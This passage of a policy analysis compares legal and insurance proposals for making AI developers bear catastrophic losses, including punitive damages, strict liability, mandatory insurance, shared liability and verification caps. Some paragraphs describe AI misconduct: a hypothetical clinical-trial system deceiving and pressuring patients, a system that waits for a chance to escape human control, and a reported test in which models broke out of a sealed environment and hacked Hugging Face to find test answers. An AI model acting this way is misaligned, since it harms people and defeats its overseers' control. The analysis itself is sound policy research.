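Detailed safety rules in shipping and space launch make it hard to isolate the effect of liability. AI developers face fewer such rules, so liability might influence them more. They also have less evidence for estimating their risks. The FAA can simulate where pieces of a rocket would land, and tankers change little from year to year. AI developers often replace their models within months, so several safe years with old models are weak evidence that a new one is safe.

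The largest difference may be that people can cause AI disasters on purpose. Preventing one tanker accident does not cause another, but a criminal whom one developer turns away can try a different model. Suppose half the attackers blocked by the developer in the example would succeed with a rival's model. The first $10 million of safeguards would then prevent $25 million of expected harm instead of $50 million. It would still save the developer the full $102.5 million, because the rival would face the lawsuits and lose the customers.

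## Proposals to make AI developers bear or insure catastrophic losses

Once a disaster has used up everything a developer can pay, any further harm costs the developer nothing. Lawyers and policy researchers have suggested several ways to address this problem. Some would charge developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens. Others would make rivals, insurers or the government cover part of the losses, partly so that someone with money at stake watches the developer closely.

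### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticized SB 3444, wants courts to use small accidents to charge developers for the risk of large ones. Weil's main article on the idea, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

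In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the developer could not have been confident that the system would misbehave in such a limited way, so Weil would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Each plaintiff would receive:

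S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages the model could be expected to cause.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve such injuries also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average for all injuries small enough to compensate.

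Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm, N, is $1 billion. The developer expects to owe $50 million in ordinary damages, including $5 million to the patients. If their injuries have an average link to catastrophic risk, they receive a tenth of N, or $100 million, on top of the $5 million. Over all its cases, the developer expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, equal to the expected harm. A safeguard that halved either the chance of the disaster or its severity would therefore save the developer $500 million in expected punitive damages, even if no disaster ever happened.

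Developers might work on preventing embarrassing near misses instead of catastrophes. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says it is why the formula gives so much weight to the link between an injury and the catastrophic risk. Making near misses rarer without reducing N would not lower the expected punitive damages, because each remaining award would be larger. But a developer that eliminated near misses would pay nothing, however dangerous its model was.

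The formula can also produce awards too large to pay when near misses are rare. Suppose the only possible near miss is a $50 million accident with a 10% chance. CT is then $5 million, and the formula gives an award of $10 billion. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the award would be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil suggests that courts could instead use the harm a model has actually done as CT. In the 10% case the award would then be $1 billion, but the developer would expect to pay only $100 million for a $1 billion risk.

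The most dangerous models may give the least warning. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely.

Still, some warning shots do happen, and CSIS describes one from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. They touched no customer data, so ordinary damages might be small. Under Weil's formula, a court would also have to consider how likely the same behavior was to cause a catastrophe.

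Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could answer such a question consistently. Trout adds that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that developers might see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil proposes estimating the risk from tests of the model. For each route to disaster, evaluators would estimate how likely the model is to be capable of following it and how likely it is to do so. Even so, if experts' estimates of the risk in the example ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000, the patients' award could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million.

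### A model bill for strict liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill that any state could adopt. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers would be liable no matter how careful they had been, even if the model had acted unexpectedly.

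The bill addresses the difficulty of proving fault. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is held by a few companies. In the earlier example, victims of a $20 billion disaster had a 25% chance of winning, so the developer expected to pay $5 billion. If strict liability raised that chance to 75%, the expected payment would rise to $15 billion. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

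The bill also directs claims to companies more likely to be able to pay. It exempts businesses that merely use a frontier model or build products with it, and it voids contracts that require these businesses to cover the developer's liability. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any version of the model for five years, so a small company could not shield the original developer by retraining the model and going bankrupt after an accident.

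However, the bill does not require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, so it does little about harm too large for even the richest developer to pay for. Under a negligence rule, companies with limited assets can avoid liability by taking proper care, but the bill gives up this main advantage because a developer that took proper care could still lose everything.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection to strict liability. Many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. Broader liability leads companies to insure against the same injuries, and customers pay for that insurance through higher prices. People could be worse off if the added insurance costs more than the extra safety is worth. The objection is weaker for this bill than for everyday injuries, because the bill covers only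 rare events and a handful of developers, and few people have insurance that would cover most of their losses in a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes only

In a 2025 paper, Trout proposes requiring AI developers to buy insurance against specific catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI risks and could benefit from more demand for such insurance, though it did not fund the paper.

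Trout's mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating, and the policy could not exclude the named catastrophes. Developers could not use a captive, which is an insurer they own, because it would bring in no outsider with a reason to question their decisions.

He contrasts this with a broader mandate that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would probably exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If it didn't, they would still have too little at stake to employ specialists in preventing catastrophes, and most would just collect premiums and wait for claims.

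Insurers are unlikely to offer $2 billion of cover willingly. The insurers Trout spoke to suggested that a few might sell policies of a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

Trout proposes that the developers form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them to assess risks. If the developers could not agree to form one, the government would force insurers to cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

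Premiums alone would not make developers spend enough on prevention, because they reflect only losses up to the policy limit. If a developer had a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, spending $10 million to cut that risk by a tenth would reduce the fair premium for $2 billion of cover by only $1 million. The mandate therefore depends on the insurer inspecting its members and refusing to cover those without adequate precautions.

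Trout thinks that above some high level of liability, more liability adds little to safety efforts. That is plausible for precautions that prevent accidents, but in the economic models, a company may pay for a measure that makes accidents less severe only if the limit on its liability exceeds the harm an accident would still cause with the measure in place.

Insurance probably won't work without liability, according to comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). A liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so if victims can't win in court, the insurer has little reason to prevent harm.

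### Government insurance that developers pay for

The American government indemnifies launch companies for free. In 2024, Trout suggested that AI developers should instead pay the government to insure losses that private insurers won't cover. They would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the expected harm.

If a training run had a 0.5% chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster, the fee would be $500 million. A safeguard that cut the risk by a tenth would save the developer $50 million, and an emergency plan that halved the harm would save $250 million. The developer would have a reason to prevent or contain even a disaster that would bankrupt it.

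To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly if they each expect most of the others to do so. Developers would want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

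This method rewards honest opinions, but honest experts can still be wrong, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check their opinions against. The fee would also have to reflect each developer's precautions. Trout criticizes the old fees for nuclear indemnities because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. A fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw.

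The government could spend the fees on matching developers' contributions to safety research, with more money for projects that several of them support. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million. One that received $4 million from a single developer would get no extra money. This addresses the problem that each developer hopes a rival will pay for research that benefits them all.

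No government could compensate anyone for human extinction, so for that risk the fee would really be a tax.

### Making rivals pay the excess

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer cannot. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this "shared residual liability" and models it on the associations that pay claims when an American insurer fails. Riskier developers would pay a larger share.

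Suppose four developers can each pay $100 billion, and one causes a $400 billion disaster. That developer pays $100 billion, and the other three split the remaining $300 billion equally if they are equally risky. If a developer thinks a rival has a 0.5% chance each year of causing such a disaster, its expected bill for that risk is $500 million a year. Getting the rival to cut the risk by a tenth would save it $50 million a year, so it has a reason to share safety research and press for inspections.

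But the developer that causes the disaster still pays only $100 billion. Its incentives change only if the other developers have some power over it. Friedman expects developers to create that power themselves, for example by forming a mutual insurer, as some large American law firms have done, or by signing joint safety agreements. Developers racing each other may be less willing than law firms to let rivals see how they build and test their models.

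Friedman suggests setting the shares with a formula that takes account of computing power and AI revenue, but under those two measures a smaller developer would owe less whether or not it was careful. The rivals may also be unable to pay, because a catastrophe that turned the public against AI could destroy much of their value just as they received a bill for $300 billion.

### Catastrophe bonds and a government backstop

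Trout is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report whose 37 authors include Weil, several insurers and brokers, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Like his 2025 paper, it supports a mutual for frontier developers. It also considers catastrophe bonds, which would bring in money from outside the insurance industry.

An insurer might sell $1 billion of catastrophe bonds to investors. If a specified AI disaster happened, the insurer would keep the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors would get it back with interest. The interest rate would also roughly indicate how likely investors thought the disaster was, which might help insurers set premiums.

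That information would be poor for the rarest disasters. Investors know much less about a model than its developer does, and they want extra interest for taking any unusual risk. If they demanded an extra 4% a year, nobody could tell whether they thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The bonds are also expensive because investors must put up all the money in advance. In the cyber insurance market, such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover. The report concludes that the bonds cannot replace inspections and safety standards.

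For losses too large for private investors, the report suggests a layered system like the one for nuclear power. Private insurance would pay first, then the industry as a whole, then the government. CSIS puts the first layer at roughly $500 million and the second in the low tens of billions. If the industry layer were $30 billion, the government would pay nearly $70 billion of the losses from a $100 billion disaster.

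Such a promise could create moral hazard, and the report cites evidence that the government's backstop for terrorism insurance has done so. The report argues that the government would probably have to help after a catastrophe anyway. By agreeing in advance, the government could charge premiums and demand better security and more transparency from developers. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of what models can do. Whether this made developers more careful would depend on how strict the security and transparency requirements were.

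### Can insurers judge the risk?

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on their research into cyber insurance and doubt that insurers can regulate AI safety effectively. According to CSIS's summary of that research, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance criminals by reimbursing customers who paid ransoms. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find it very hard to tell which AI companies are riskier.

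Trout replies that an insurer can demand specific precautions without knowing exactly how much they reduce the risk. It can also base premiums on the size of a company's operations, which would discourage developers from releasing models too widely but give them no reason to make each model safer.

A mutual insurer with a few large members would avoid some of the problems of cyber insurance, but the companies it was supposed to restrain would own it. They might all prefer lenient standards if strict ones slowed them down.

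The paper for CSIS, by Gregory Allen, argues that cyber insurance failed as a regulator because insurers lacked shared data and standards. Allen recommends four steps:

- Build a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports and a legal duty to report severe incidents.
- Bring state and federal officials together to review AI exclusions, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
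- Prepare a layered government backstop for catastrophic losses, once there is enough data to design it.
- License independent organizations to verify AI companies' safety work.

These steps aim mainly to help businesses adopt AI and would help more with common harms than with catastrophes. A database of chatbot errors is little help in estimating the chance of a biological attack, although reports of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in would be more useful. Two other insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a market will develop by itself. Allen answers that if they are right, a backstop would cost nothing, because the government would never have to pay. But a backstop could still do harm if it made developers less careful.

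In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the government make insurers put a price on hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Before a disaster happens, this could show insurers how much they stand to lose, but it would help less in estimating how likely the disaster is.

### A cap in return for verified safety work

A legislature could also offer developers a liability cap if they prove that they have taken proper precautions. The SAFETY Act, a federal law passed in 2002, similarly limits liability for antiterrorism technology that the government has approved. Such an offer rewards safety work before an accident, and it could work even if managers underestimate the risk, because they only have to follow a clear standard. In the laboratory experiments, people often followed clear standards better than they responded to expected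 losses.

The offer would not improve every developer's behavior. Suppose the developer with a 0.5% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe can have its damages capped at $5 billion if it does all the worthwhile prevention, which costs $160 million a year. Accepting would cost it about $165 million a year, including expected damages. The table compares this with its position under full strict liability, ignoring its other losses from a catastrophe.

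| Most the developer could pay | Prevention without the offer | Total expected cost without the offer | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 | $50 million | Refuses |
| $60 billion | $110 million | $204 million | Accepts and spends $50 million more |
| $100 billion or more | $160 million | $253 million | Accepts but spends no more |

The cap improves safety only if the developer could pay between about $40 billion and $100 billion. A poorer developer finds it cheaper to risk liability than to do the safety work. A richer one would have done the work anyway, so the cap only shifts $95 billion of losses to the victims. Offering the richest developers a cap is therefore justified only if they neglect catastrophes for other reasons, such as overconfidence or competition.

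Several states are considering rewards for verification. A bill in Ohio would have the attorney general license private verifiers. Courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked. According to CSIS, victims could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden serious risks. The bill was still in committee in August 2026. Connecticut has passed a milder law, and courts there will give verification some weight as evidence. Its trial program begins in July 2027.

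*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified companies. Ohio's liability protection would be hard for a company to lose through carelessness alone. American oil law offers a better model, because a company can lose its liability cap by breaking a safety rule, even after an inspection.

A capped developer would also have little reason to limit the severity of a disaster beyond what the verifier required. The verifier would therefore have to check emergency plans and run drills, as well as test whether safeguards stop people from misusing the model. It would need access to unreleased models and internal records, and would have to repeat its checks whenever a model changed substantially. Checking the safety budget would not be enough, because a company could spend $160 million on ineffective measures.

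Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks shopped around for favorable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this model of verification, sponsored Allen's paper.) These rules would help, but a verifier could still lose business by being strict. A regulator could remove that pressure by assigning verifiers to developers and setting the verifiers' fees.

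### The proposals side by side

The table assumes that each proposal takes effect on its own.

| Proposal | Who pays above the developer's limit? | Does it reward work against catastrophes before one happens? | What must someone measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Nobody | Yes, if near misses are likely enough | The catastrophic risk when the developer trained or released the model, and its link to each near miss |
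| Strict liability for catastrophes | Nobody, unless another developer helped build the model | No | The harm, and whether the model caused it |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Yes, if the insurer checks precautions | Each developer's precautions |
| Government insurance with fees | The government | Yes, through lower fees | The chance and cost of a catastrophe for each developer |
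| Shared residual liability | Other frontier developers | Partly, through pressure from rivals | How risky each developer is |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, up to the value of the bonds | Only if safer developers pay less | Whether the specified disaster has happened, and how likely it is |
| Layered government backstop | The industry, then the government | Only if premiums or conditions depend on safety | The total loss, and whether it qualifies |
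| Cap for verified safety work | Nobody, so victims bear the loss | Yes, for developers with enough to lose | Whether precautions against catastrophes work |
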